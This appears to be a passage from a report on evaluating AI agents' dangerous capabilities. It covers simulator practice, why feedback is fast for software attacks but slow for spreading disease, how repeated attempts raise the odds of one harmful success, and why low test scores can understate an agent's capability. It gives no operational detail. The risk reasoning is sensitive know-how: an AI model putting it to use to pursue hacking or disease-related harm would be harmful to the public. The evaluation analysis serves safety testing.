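An agent can also practise in a simulator, as the card-game team did, or forecast with programs it writes itself, as the best agents in *CEO-Bench* did. Both approaches reduce the number of real trials, but they depend on accurate rules or measurements, which are scarce for how voters or soldiers react. An agent that practised against a wrong model of those reactions would learn poor strategies and be confident in them.

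Feedback also differs greatly from one danger to another. Someone who attacks a piece of software can often install a copy, try an attack, see at once whether it worked and restore the copy. The argument from poor feedback is therefore weak for hacking. It is stronger for growing and spreading a disease, which involves slow experiments with noisy results. Similarly, the rapid growth in learning speed measured on *EdgeBench* comes from tasks with frequent scoring, and it may not carry over to tasks where a result takes months.

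Even where feedback is poor, an agent that is bad at long tasks in general could still be good at one harmful task. The theorem links world models to competence across a wide range of goals, but a person who wants to cause harm may need only one goal, a few hundred attempts and a single success. An agent with a 1 per cent success rate has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Repeated attempts help less when a failure gives the attacker away, so whether failures are noticed and have serious consequences for the attacker is often more important than the average success rate.

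A low score on a test of long tasks is also ambiguous, since an agent can behave badly either because its model of the world is wrong or because it plans badly with a good one. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claim about the transitions that fail their check. Better planning, instructions or tools could fix the second problem quickly, without any new experience. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent could do for a determined user should therefore also test it with the best available instructions and a simulator, which greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's choices in the card game.
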